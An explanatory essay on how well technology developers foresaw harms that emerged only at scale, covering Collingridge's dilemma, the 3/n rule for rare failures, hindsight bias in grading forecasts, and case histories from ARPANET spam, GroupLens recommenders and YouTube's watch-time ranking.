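# How well technology developers anticipated harms that appeared only at scale

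## How can a product that is safe in tests do harm once millions use it?

Companies that build social networks, chatbots and recommender systems (software that picks what a person sees next) usually test them before release. Employees try the product, contractors try to break it, and a small share of users gets it early. A *harm at scale* is one that is absent or invisible in these tests and small trials but appears once use is very wide. It depends on *exposure*, the amount of use a system gets, which can be measured in people, sessions or queries. Developers have written about such harms for decades in research papers, securities filings and internal memos, and more recently in the safety documents that AI companies publish with their models. Comparing those texts with later events gives some idea of how well developers foresaw harms and how far to trust a forecast about the next system.

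A minor case from May 2024 illustrates much of the problem. Google had just opened AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. Google (2024) says its tests before launch included red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), samples of typical queries and a trial on some real search traffic. Within a couple of weeks, people were sharing screenshots of odd answers. Many were fake, but the real ones included advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza, and an answer about eating rocks that drew on a satirical article. Practically nobody had searched "How many rocks should I eat?" before those screenshots spread, so a sample of typical queries had almost no chance of including it.

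### Unintended, unanticipated and unforeseeable

Nobody at Google wanted that answer, but whether Google could have foreseen it is a separate question, and everyday language blurs the two. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote of the "unanticipated consequences" of purposive action, meaning outcomes that the person acting did not foresee. Most researchers now say "unintended consequences" instead. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023), a study based on interviews with computer scientists, explains why the change matters. Unanticipated consequences are always unintended, but people can also anticipate a consequence without intending it. "Unintended" is therefore a convenient excuse, because it covers both harm that nobody foresaw and harm that somebody described in a memo and decided to accept.

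"Unforeseeable" is narrower still. Calling a harm unforeseeable is a judgment that nobody could have worked it out from what people knew at the time, whereas calling it unanticipated only describes what its makers expected. Car makers never intended exhaust to cause smog. The early ones didn't anticipate it either, and they have a fair claim that it was unforeseeable, because nobody yet understood the chemistry. Car makers could no longer claim that after Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car emissions in the 1950s, though the smog was still unintended.

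Merton gave five reasons why people fail to anticipate the consequences of their actions. The first is ignorance, when the knowledge does not exist or people must decide before they can get it. The second is error, often because they assume that what worked last time will work again. The third is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider the others. The fourth is basic values, when people think an action is right in itself and so never ask where it leads. Finally, a public prediction can prove wrong because people hear it and change what they do.

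A harm is unforeseeable only if the knowledge needed to predict it was unavailable. A team that launches on schedule to meet the year's growth target may miss a consequence that an outsider would have spotted quickly. Successful warnings also make it harder to judge later how well harms were predicted, because a warning that leads to a repair prevents the harm and then looks like a false alarm.

### Collingridge's dilemma

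David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). Once the need is clear, he argued, change has become slow and expensive. Early on, a developer could redesign the product at little cost but has no evidence of harm to justify doing so. Wide use provides that evidence, but it also brings customers, suppliers and investors who have reasons to keep the product as it is.

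In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. They also note that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" or "late". That vagueness is more awkward for software, where late changes are technically easy because a company can send an update to every user overnight. But the system still becomes harder to change as other products and people's livelihoods come to depend on it, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

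The dilemma is also weaker in some fields than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews several decades of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the tension is real but that rich countries have often managed it. They did best where the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar. For example, a new factory process still emits known pollutants, and chemists can predict where those will go. The harms of aviation and nuclear power were less familiar, but those industries had a small number of competent operators who could build in many layers of precaution. Harms were hard to manage when they depended on how people responded to the technology, such as the effects of smartphones and social media on road safety and adolescent behaviour. On that reading, the products of social media and AI companies are among those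 whose harms are hardest to foresee.

Collingridge thought control was still possible. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, to prefer designs that still perform tolerably when somebody has made a mistake, and to avoid relying on any single technology. These measures do not require a correct forecast, and they reduce the harm from a wrong one. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma but skip these remedies, which take up much of his work.

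### Rare failures multiplied by exposure

Scale creates harm in at least six ways. It multiplies rare failures, sets up feedback between users and the system, attracts attackers, and brings in populations and languages that the tests left out. It also lets small effects build up over long use, and when everyone relies on the same system, one error repeats everywhere. The number of rare failures to expect can be calculated with simple arithmetic, and it is much higher than most people would guess.

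Surgeons faced this problem before software companies did. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was written for surgeons who had begun to report series of endoscopic operations with no deaths, or even no complications at all. The absence of complications in a series does not show that the risk is zero. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30.

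Suppose that each test fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n tests pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is close to 3/n for any reasonably large n.

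Suppose a chatbot passes 3,000 tests without a failure. The upper limit on its failure rate is then 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain a million failures. The true rate may well be zero, but the tests cannot rule out a million failures. If the true rate is 1 in a million, the developer has only about a 0.3% chance of seeing even one failure in 3,000 tests, but should expect about 1,000 in a billion conversations.

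| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this permits in a billion uses | Chance that the tests reveal a 1-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 3% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 95% |

Even if a product passes every test, the number of failures still possible in use is three times the number of uses divided by the number of tests. A company whose product gets ten times as much use therefore needs ten times as many tests, all passed, to keep that number the same. This is one reason researchers look for ways to extrapolate failure rates from smaller samples. The harm also depends on the kind of failure, since a thousand replies in a billion conversations that encourage a suicidal person to end their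 life are far more serious than a thousand garbled recipes.

Language models are usually tested with far fewer trials than the table lists. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) observes that safety benchmarks typically give a model each prompt one to three times, although the same model may refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. By the exact formula, three safe answers to a prompt are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on that prompt. When Broadwater sampled the same prompts many times, models with similar benchmark scores failed at substantially different rates.

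The rule also assumes that testers recognise a failure when they see one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical trial with no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If graders notice only half of the bad answers, the upper limit doubles. The opposite mistake is to treat the limit as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators want drug companies to use the rule for side effects that appear only after approval, and that this can make a side effect look more frequent than it is.

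A product can produce a large number of failures at scale even when tests could have revealed its error rate. Oumi, an AI company working for the New York Times, checked AI Overviews on 4,326 factual questions and found 85% of the answers correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. From the remaining 9%, Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, estimated roughly 225 billion wrong summaries a year. That estimate assumes that overviews appear on about half of Google's five trillion annual searches and that ordinary searches go wrong as often as benchmark questions do. The Decoder also pointed out that the study did not compare the overviews with what people would have found through ordinary search results. But any test of a hundred questions would reveal a 9% error rate, so a company that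 releases such a product knows about the errors and has decided to accept them. Google also reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. Pre-release testing can hardly detect a rate that low, yet it would still permit about 140 violations in a billion such queries.

### Harms that the arithmetic does not cover

The 3/n rule assumes that tests are a random sample of later use and that the failure rate stays constant. Feedback breaks the second assumption. When cars become more economical, each kilometre costs less and people drive more, which cancels up to a third of the fuel saving, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*. A laboratory can measure the engine's fuel consumption correctly and still miss this effect, because it comes from a change in how much people drive. Feedback is more direct in a recommender system, because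 the software learns from what people click, and people who make videos or write posts learn what it promotes. These creators have little reason to adapt to a trial that reaches one user in a thousand.

Attackers break the assumption that faults turn up at random. An attacker searches for the one-in-a-million fault that an ordinary user would hit only by accident, and can then trigger it at will or tell others how. Finding a weakness takes about the same effort whether a product has a thousand users or a billion, but the reward grows with the number of users, so a small trial attracts few attackers. Google saw a mild version of this in 2024, when it began receiving nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce wrong answers.

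When a product reaches new populations and languages, its users differ from the people sampled in its tests. Do and colleagues mention improvements in interface design that widened the gap between the groups that took part in development and the groups that did not. The rule for estimating the highest likely failure rate from tests without a failure is still of some use if it is applied to each group separately, as drug safety specialists do for age and sex. Suppose that a chatbot passed 3,000 tests without a failure, but only 30 of them were in Swahili. The upper limit on the failure rate for Swahili speakers is then nearly 10%, about a hundred times the limit for the tests as a whole.

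A product can cause cumulative harm without failing. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, worked as intended and did not poison the people who used them. But their chlorine built up in the upper atmosphere and destroyed ozone, a mechanism that Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified in the 1970s, when the gases were already in large-scale use. A tester who examined spray cans one at a time would have passed every can. Tests of single sessions would similarly miss the harm from any product whose effect on a person builds up over months.

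The remaining cause is a single error that repeats everywhere. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed some 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines and hospitals lost their systems on the same morning. Multiplying a failure rate by exposure can give the right average for such events and still mislead badly, because the failures happen all at once and those who might have helped have the same problem. Broadwater concedes a related point about language models: if repeated answers share a common cause, error margins that treat them as independent are too optimistic. More testing of the shared system helps only up to a point. Collingridge preferred many small units to a few very large ones because, according to Genus and Stirling, small units leave more ways to change course. Small units also keep one mistake from reaching everybody.

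## How can an early risk assessment be judged fairly years later?

To find out whether a developer foresaw a harm, a historian has to rely on texts written for different readers, which affects what the texts include and leave out.

### Papers, filings, memos and system cards

Research papers are often the oldest source, sometimes by years. Researchers write them to show that a method works, so the risks tend to get a paragraph near the end, and the researchers seldom control what a company builds from the idea. Impact assessments usually come when a project needs approval, and their writers tend to work for the side that wants it to go ahead. System cards, the safety documents that AI developers publish with a new model, have a similar weakness because the developer picks the tests and has normally decided to release the model by the time outsiders read the card.

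Companies listed on American stock exchanges must describe the main risks to their business in their annual reports. According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), legal teams recommend exhaustive lists of generic hazards, including natural disasters, because a warning on file helps when shareholders sue. Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires these reports, would rather companies did not have to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures*, 2026). The law firm Gibson Dunn suggests in *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* that companies present their risk factors as opinions about the future that assert nothing about past events. So when a filing warns that a harm "could"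 occur, the company may already have seen it happen. Filings are therefore good evidence of when a company disclosed a risk, but they don't reliably show what it believed about that risk.

Internal memos are more candid because their writers did not expect outsiders to read them. But whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers release the memos that show guilt, while memos that found no harm usually stay private. This applies to the Meta documents released through lawsuits over harm to young users, one of which ended in March 2026 with a $6 million verdict against Meta and Alphabet, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Defending the Disclosure Ecosystem* (2026). It helps to compare a memo with a filing from the same months, if both survive. If researchers had measured a harm in the memo that lawyers called hypothetical in the filing, the company knew more about that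 harm than it published.

### Named, ranked, measured, acted on

Developers can anticipate a harm to different degrees. They have *named* it if a dated text describes it specifically enough for a reader to tell later whether it happened. They have *ranked* it if they gave it due weight against other risks, and *measured* it if they estimated how often it would occur or how many people it would affect. They have *acted on* it if the warning changed the product.

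People can identify a harm and still badly misjudge how serious a risk it is. In 1977 the US housing department assessed a plan to build a suburb next to a firing range in Virginia. Its staff considered stray bullets but wrote that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983 a few dozen bullets hit houses and yards in the new suburb. Paul Culhane describes the case in a study of American environmental impact statements, published in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987).

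Different people may deserve credit for the four steps. An engineer can name, rank and measure a harm without the authority to change anything. In that case, the engineer showed good foresight and the company made poor use of it.

The date of the warning matters as well. Before design there is little evidence, as Collingridge noted, so even a rough warning deserves credit and a missing one is easier to excuse. Before launch, the developer has test results and a growth plan, and can be expected to work out what the results imply at the planned scale. After launch but before wide use, the developer has complaints and usage data, so naming the harm takes little foresight. It matters more whether anybody acted before the product grew.

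### Why long lists score well

A predicted harm that occurs is a *hit*, an unpredicted harm that occurs is a *miss*, and a predicted harm that never occurs is a *false alarm*. The 1850s surveys for the first American transcontinental railroad contain a major miss. The surveyors compared routes by gradient, tunnelling, fuel, snow and cost. As Larry Thompson and Wayne Wetzel point out in the same Environment Canada volume, the surveyors never mentioned in their reports that the railroad might bring the bison close to extinction.

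Anyone can avoid misses by predicting everything. Suppose a company lists 60 risks and six come true. Its record of six hits and no misses looks perfect only if the 54 false alarms are ignored.

A vague prediction can hardly fail. Culhane had to grade a forecast that schools in St. Paul, Minnesota, had "sufficient capacity" for the children from a new housing development. The local school had about 300 pupils and had once had almost 600, so any result from a fall in numbers to a doubling would have fitted the forecast. Its accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of skill, although, as Culhane says, it was a sensible remark for a planner to make. A correct prediction should count for much only if it specified who would suffer what harm, and how.

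### Hindsight

People who know how an event turned out find the outcome more predictable than it was. The classic evidence is Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group, chosen at random, read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating which outcome had happened. The sentence named a different outcome for each group, so it was false for three of them. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

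In one of Fischhoff's six comparisons, students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The six comparisons covered 24 reported outcomes, and all 24 seemed more likely to the students who believed they had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. Unlikely outcomes had the largest relative increases.

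Students who believed the British had won also gave much more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after some serious setbacks. Similarly, once a harm has occurred, a memo that raised concerns about it stands out from hundreds of others that looked just as important at the time.

Two follow-up experiments come closer to what a historian or a jury has to do. Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who hadn't been told it. Another 94 students had to guess how likely students who didn't know the outcome had rated it, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

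Later experiments give more reason to think people can correct for this. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who gave a hindsight estimate and then a foresight estimate lowered their average from 59% to 49%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that people rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them. But their memories of their own forecasts still shifted toward what had happened, which is a good reason to prefer an old memo to an executive's recollection of it. A careful grader can record both a hindsight and a foresight judgment, and read the whole document, including the risks its author thought more urgent.

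### Prevented harms and disputed causes

A successful warning is often hard to tell from a false alarm. In 1974 the US Army Corps of Engineers planned to blast rock from a shipping channel near Boston, close to some petroleum tanks. It promised that ground vibration at the nearest building would not exceed 0.5 inches per second, and hired a consultant to measure every blast. On 36 days of blasting, only three readings went above 0.23. For comparison, a small child jumping on a carpeted floor produced 0.52. We can't tell from the readings alone whether the danger was never serious or the limit made the crews careful.

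When a developer heeded a warning and the harm did not appear, comparison with a place where nobody took the precaution, or with a period before it began, can help assess the warning. If the harm occurred in either, the warning was probably right. Without such a comparison, the warning should be graded "unknown", because calling it a false alarm would penalize the developer for heeding it.

The cause can also be hard to establish even when the outcome is clear. The same channel work was supposed to bring in deeper tankers, but the number of deep-draft ships fell from 30 to 50 a year to 15 to 25, because the power station that was their main customer closed just as the work finished. Culhane correctly marked the forecast as wrong, but what the engineers had misjudged was the oil trade.

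It is especially hard to tell whether a social network or a chatbot caused a harm, because nearly everyone starts using it within a few years and there may be no comparable group without it. The grader can then leave open whether the prediction was correct and still assess whether the developer named a plausible mechanism and tried to measure it.

### Grading an invented memo

Suppose that in March 2015, six weeks before a national launch, the product manager of a navigation app lists fourteen risks in a memo. A thousand drivers in one city have tried the app. Server failure is first on the list. The ninth risk, marked "low likelihood", is that shortcuts will divert through traffic onto residential streets. The manager proposes limiting how many cars the app may send down any one street, but the company postpones the limit. Two years later the app has 200,000 users in that city, and residents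 of several side streets count hundreds of extra cars an hour. The company adds the limit in 2018, after the city complains.

The manager specifically named the harm, explaining how it would happen and which group it would hurt. A line about "possible negative effects on communities" would have deserved no credit.

The ranking takes more care to judge, because anyone who knows about the traffic will want to move the ninth risk to the top. No resident had complained by March 2015, but a thousand drivers across a whole city were too few for anyone to notice. The manager did know that the company planned to grow 200-fold and that this risk would grow with it, which was reason enough to rank it higher. The ranking was a mistake, though an understandable one.

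Nobody measured the harm, although it could have been done. If the trial logs had shown that three of the thousand drivers took a particular shortcut in a typical rush hour, then two hundred times as many users would have meant 600 cars an hour. The real figure would be lower because the app would choose other routes once the street clogged, but even 200 cars an hour would have alarmed residents.

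The company acted three years late, although it could have added the limit before launch with a few weeks' work. Overall, the traffic prediction is a hit, but it clearly passes only one of the four tests. The memo's other thirteen risks also need grades. If two of them came true, the memo contains three hits and eleven false alarms, which makes the correct prediction about traffic less impressive.

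### How well other fields predict

Software companies can't fairly be expected to foresee everything, but their forecasts can be compared with those in fields that check their predictions. American federal agencies have had to write environmental impact statements for major projects since 1970. Culhane examined 29 of these statements, for projects such as dams, highways and nuclear plants, and found 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter contained numbers, and only one gave a numerical probability.

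Culhane's team then compared 239 of the forecasts with what happened. It rated 65 as close and 15 as plainly inconsistent with events. Another 64 were vague forecasts whose range included the outcome. Counting those as successes raises the success rate from 27% to 54%. The team found three impacts that nobody had anticipated and five more that the statements had badly understated.

Of the four steps, the agencies did well at naming harms but poorly at measuring them. They were also reluctant to rank harms highly. When they stated how significant an impact would be, they called it insignificant seven times as often as significant. They generally kept their promises to reduce harm. Their forecasts were worst for the impacts that people had fought over, where decision-makers most need a good forecast.

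Other audits found broadly similar results. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* covers 865 predictions from 28 British projects. The auditors could check only 488, and found 383 accurate or nearly so. That is 79% of the predictions they could check and 44% of the total. R.C. Buckley's 1991 review of 181 Australian statements put accuracy below 50%, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments*, which reports the figure third-hand. The figure could mean that most predictions were wrong or that the typical one missed by a wide margin, so it is hard to compare with the others. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, concludes that assessors rarely overlook an impact altogether but often get its size wrong.

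Drug approval looks less reassuring, even though companies must first test their products on people. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had a new safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a label) or a public safety notice. The first problem typically came 4.2 years after approval. Only three drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons.

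The share of drugs found to have safety problems after approval depends heavily on what counts as a problem. An earlier estimate cited in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, which counts only new boxed warnings and withdrawals, is 20% over 25 years. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, included ordinary label warnings and found 69% among 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on limited evidence. The main trials behind such approvals are small, with a median of 164 patients according to *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents*. By the 3/n rule, a side effect that never appeared among 164 patients could still affect nearly one in 50.

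How hard people look for harms also affects how many they find. Mooghali and colleagues found later safety actions for 12 of the 13 drugs whose makers had to include safety analyses in their follow-up studies, compared with 24 of the other 39. Likewise, a company that studies its users closely will tend to have a worse-looking record than one that doesn't.

None of these percentages can serve as a standard for judging forecasts about software. The drug figures count regulators' actions, some of which may concern side effects the maker already suspected, so 32% is not the rate at which makers missed harms. Culhane's team relied partly on 120 interviews to find unexpected impacts, and people may not notice harms that are slow or thinly spread. The agencies had also built many dams and highways before, whereas the first social networks had few precedents. A drug remains the same compound after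 approval, but a company can change its software every week while millions of people are using it.

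## What did the builders of early networks and recommender systems warn about?

The people who built the first computer networks had almost no precedents to learn from, but some of them wrote down what could go wrong. In November 1975 the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet, connected a few dozen sites. Postel (1975), in *On the Junk Mail Problem*, pointed out that a computer on this network could not refuse messages. It had to read each one before discarding it, so a single faulty machine could swamp another and slow the network for everyone else. Postel suggested that a computer should be able to have the network stop delivering messages from a particular source, which it could identify by counting the unwanted messages from each source.

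An advertiser first emailed a few hundred ARPANET users in 1978. Mass spam came in the mid-1990s, and its best-known early case was in April 1994, when two American lawyers posted an advertisement to thousands of Usenet discussion groups. Postel's note therefore came almost twenty years before mass spam. A contributor to the network operators' mailing list NANOG (1998) praised its "great vision", and CircleID (2008) credited Postel with predicting blacklists and limits on sending.

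Postel's note anticipated only part of the spam problem. He saw that unwanted mail would burden recipients, but he was worried about machines that broke down or were "simply annoying". He did not mention anyone who might profit from sending junk, the motive that made spam so common. The block he proposed also works only if the sender keeps the same address, as a broken computer would, and spammers change theirs.

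### Ratings, free riders and pseudonyms

Recommender systems began as a way to cope with too many messages that people had sent in good faith. By January 1994 Usenet had more than 8,000 discussion groups, and over 140,000 people had posted in the previous two weeks. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described software that collected readers' ratings of articles on a scale of 1 to 5. It then predicted how a reader would rate a new article, giving most weight to the ratings of people who had agreed with that reader before. Only eleven people had taken part in the pilot tests, seven in one and four in the other.

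The builders wrote several pages about social effects. They expected too few ratings, because people could wait for others to rate articles instead of making the effort themselves. The problem had already appeared on a small scale in their pilot, when the four testers dropped a busy film group because none of them was willing to read a quarter of it.

Resnick and Varian (1997) gave the field its name in *Recommender systems*. They repeated the warning about free-riding and also raised concerns about privacy and manipulated ratings. They wrote that the owners of a product "may generate mountains of positive recommendations" for it and negative ones for its competitors.

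The warning about manipulation was clearly right. It also corrected a mistake in the GroupLens paper, which had argued that people had a reason to rate honestly because false ratings would spoil their own predictions. An author who praises their own book under ten names doesn't care about the predictions those accounts receive. By 2004 John Riedl, one of the builders of GroupLens, had co-written a paper on how to attack recommender systems, and *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (2009) cites several others on attacks and defences. Amazon said it blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023.

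Resnick and colleagues also predicted, more specifically, that if the first readers rated an article too highly, others would read it and correct the score, but that an article with poor early ratings might never get another reader. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings* describes an experiment whose results went against this prediction. Researchers added a single fake vote to comments on a news site. According to sciencehabit, in *Why You Shouldn't Trust Internet Comments*, a fake up vote made further positive votes 32% more likely and raised the final score by about 25%, while later voters usually cancelled out a fake down vote. However, the experiment does not settle the matter, because one down vote did not hide a comment, and the GroupLens team was worried about articles that nobody opens.

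The builders saw the danger to privacy but put too much faith in pseudonyms. GroupLens let people rate under pseudonyms, and Netflix used much the same protection in 2006, replacing names with numbers when it released 100 million film ratings from about 480,000 subscribers for a contest. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that anyone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, and their dates to within two weeks, could pick out that person's record 99% of the time, even if two of the eight ratings were wrong. They then identified two subscribers by comparing the data with public reviews on the film site IMDb. *When being Weak is Brave* had warned in 2001 that recommendations could expose individuals whose tastes link otherwise separate groups.

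Free-riding was the easiest problem to fix. GroupLens recorded how long people spent on each article, but did not yet use those times to predict scores. Later systems treated every click and every minute of viewing as a rating, so nobody could use them without contributing. But software that learns from behaviour will recommend whatever holds people's attention, including things they later wish they had skipped.

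Resnick and Varian's abstract does not list compulsive use among the problems. 4TU.Ethics and Technology's *The Baptism of “Recommender Systems”* (2026) blames the name, arguing that "recommender" suggests helpful advice and draws attention away from influence. The name may have had some effect, but a simpler explanation is that the GroupLens team gained nothing when people read for longer. Other researchers had seen signs of compulsive use by then. A paper published the same month as Resnick and Varian's quotes a psychologist in Peru who had become "obsessed" with the internet and spent all his free time online. The paper used him to illustrate a different worry, that people would drift away from their neighbours.

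### A model of online tribes

Resnick and colleagues also worried in the GroupLens paper that readers who followed only people with similar tastes might split into "many small tribes", though they thought some splitting was desirable and expected people to belong to several groups at once. In 1996, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, two MIT researchers, modeled the question mathematically. The longer version, *Electronic Communities* (1997), assumed that the internet lets people reach more and more others but that they have time for only a few.

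The model describes each person by a list P of how much they know about each topic. The similarity of two people, i and j, is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

Sᵢⱼ = (Pᵢ · Pⱼ) / (‖Pᵢ‖ ‖Pⱼ‖)

The similarity between two people's knowledge equals 1 if they know about the same topics in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no topic in common. Suppose a baker's knowledge of baking, brewing and meat is (2, 1, 0) and a brewer's is (1, 2, 0). Their similarity is (2 + 2) / (√5 × √5), or 0.8. If the baker then spends all their time online with other bakers, and the brewer with other brewers, their lists might become (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), which would reduce their similarity to 0.

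In one of the paper's examples, twelve people of three types have two contacts each. Their average similarity is 0.69 if they will talk to anybody, 0.44 if they reserve one contact for their own type and 0.25 if they reserve both. In general, easier communication divides people if they want narrower company than their neighbourhood provides and mixes them if they want more variety. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson also described a feedback loop in which people filter for an interest, the interest sharpens, and they then filter more strictly. They insisted that "no single scenario is inevitable".

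This forecast is better than most because it specifies when the harm would not occur. But it depends on how much variety people want, which nobody had measured.

### How engagement ranking works

GroupLens tried to predict the rating a reader would choose to give. Engagement ranking orders content by the predicted chance that a user will click, watch, comment or share. YouTube's engineers described their version in a 2016 paper, which Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* summarises. One neural network uses a person's viewing history to narrow the catalogue to a list of candidates, and a second ranks them.

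In a typical design, the second step starts by estimating the probability p of each kind of response. The company gives each response a weight w, according to how much it wants that response, and the software adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

The system shows the user the highest-scoring items first, then records what the user does and learns from it. Facebook's 2018 ranking change altered the weights used to calculate such scores.

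Suppose a video site weights a click at 1, a comment at 10 and a share at 20, and has three candidate videos for one viewer. The figures are invented.

| Video | Click | Comment | Share | Score | Chance the viewer would call it time well spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repair lesson | 10% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.35 | 90% |
| Football highlights | 25% | 1% | 1% | 0.55 | 75% |
| Celebrity feud | 30% | 4% | 2% | 1.10 | 25% |

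The feud ranks first by a wide margin, with a score of 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 1.10, although it is the video the viewer is least likely to value. The system is working as designed, and every prediction in the table may be accurate. The company could survey its users and add their answers, shown in the last column, to the formula. With a weight of 1 on the survey answer, the feud still ranks first with 1.35, ahead of the football at 1.30 and the repair lesson at 1.25. With a weight of 2, the repair lesson ranks first.

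The people who write the software may not choose its objective. At a conference in 2017, someone asked Paul Covington, who co-wrote YouTube's 2016 paper, how the engineers picked theirs. He answered that the product division named a metric and the engineers increased it.

### YouTube's switch to watch time

In 2011, YouTube measured success by views. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* tells the story through Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations. Software that maximised clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Someone looking for footage of a fight would click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and keep trying other videos, and the system would count each of these disappointing views as a success.

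On 15 March 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching. Views fell by about 20% in a day, and Goodrow took calls from people who had made a living from misleading videos. Viewing time rose. YouTube (2012) told creators that when viewers watched more, it "signals to us that they're happier", and would bring in more revenue. It had noticed that some creators were already changing the length of their videos to suit the new ranking, and advised them not to bother.

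The change fixed the problem it was meant to fix. Its weak point was the assumption that people who watch for longer are happier, which Goodrow later qualified. "Not all watchtime is equal," Goodrow wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), recalling late nights spent on random videos. By then YouTube was asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and training a model to predict how everyone else would have rated them. Viewers could also correct the system with a "Not interested" button, but *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that 44% of the 300 American adult YouTube users surveyed were unaware of it.

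The more serious criticism concerns falsehoods and extremism. For the Bloomberg investigation *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*, Bergen (2019) spoke with more than twenty current and recent staff. After switching to watch time, YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in October 2016. Misinformation and political extremism rarely came up inside the company before that year's American election. "I don't know if we really picked up our heads," a former senior manager said. The engineers' paper from that autumn does not mention either subject.

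Some Google employees warned about YouTube's recommendations. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer, proposed before leaving in 2016 that YouTube stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules. The head of policy received the idea and YouTube turned it down, then adopted much the same measure in January 2019. Years earlier, according to Bergen, moderators had already removed some videos praising anorexia from recommendations. Google did heed one warning in 2017, when its chief executive rejected a plan to pay creators according to engagement, partly for fear of making filter bubbles worse. Another insider, however, said the plan was simply too complicated.

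Much of this evidence comes from people recalling their own foresight after a scandal, and people tend to remember foreseeing more than they did. YouTube also denies that it put engagement above everything else. But Zunger identified the harm and proposed a workable fix, so the delay of more than two years was a failure to act.

### Did recommendations trap or radicalise people?

The two best-known predictions about these systems came from outsiders. Eli Pariser, an American activist, argued in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that personalisation would hide opposing views from people. Later critics, including the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci in 2018, argued that YouTube led viewers towards ever more extreme videos.

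Audits of YouTube find that its recommendations narrow somewhat. Researchers writing for Brookings asked more than 500 real users to follow recommendations from their own accounts. The suggestions became slightly narrower in ideology and moved a little to the right, but few users reached extremist material. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) found a stronger effect with 100,000 automated accounts, especially on the right. But unlike a person, an automated account just follows its instructions and can't get bored or annoyed and leave.

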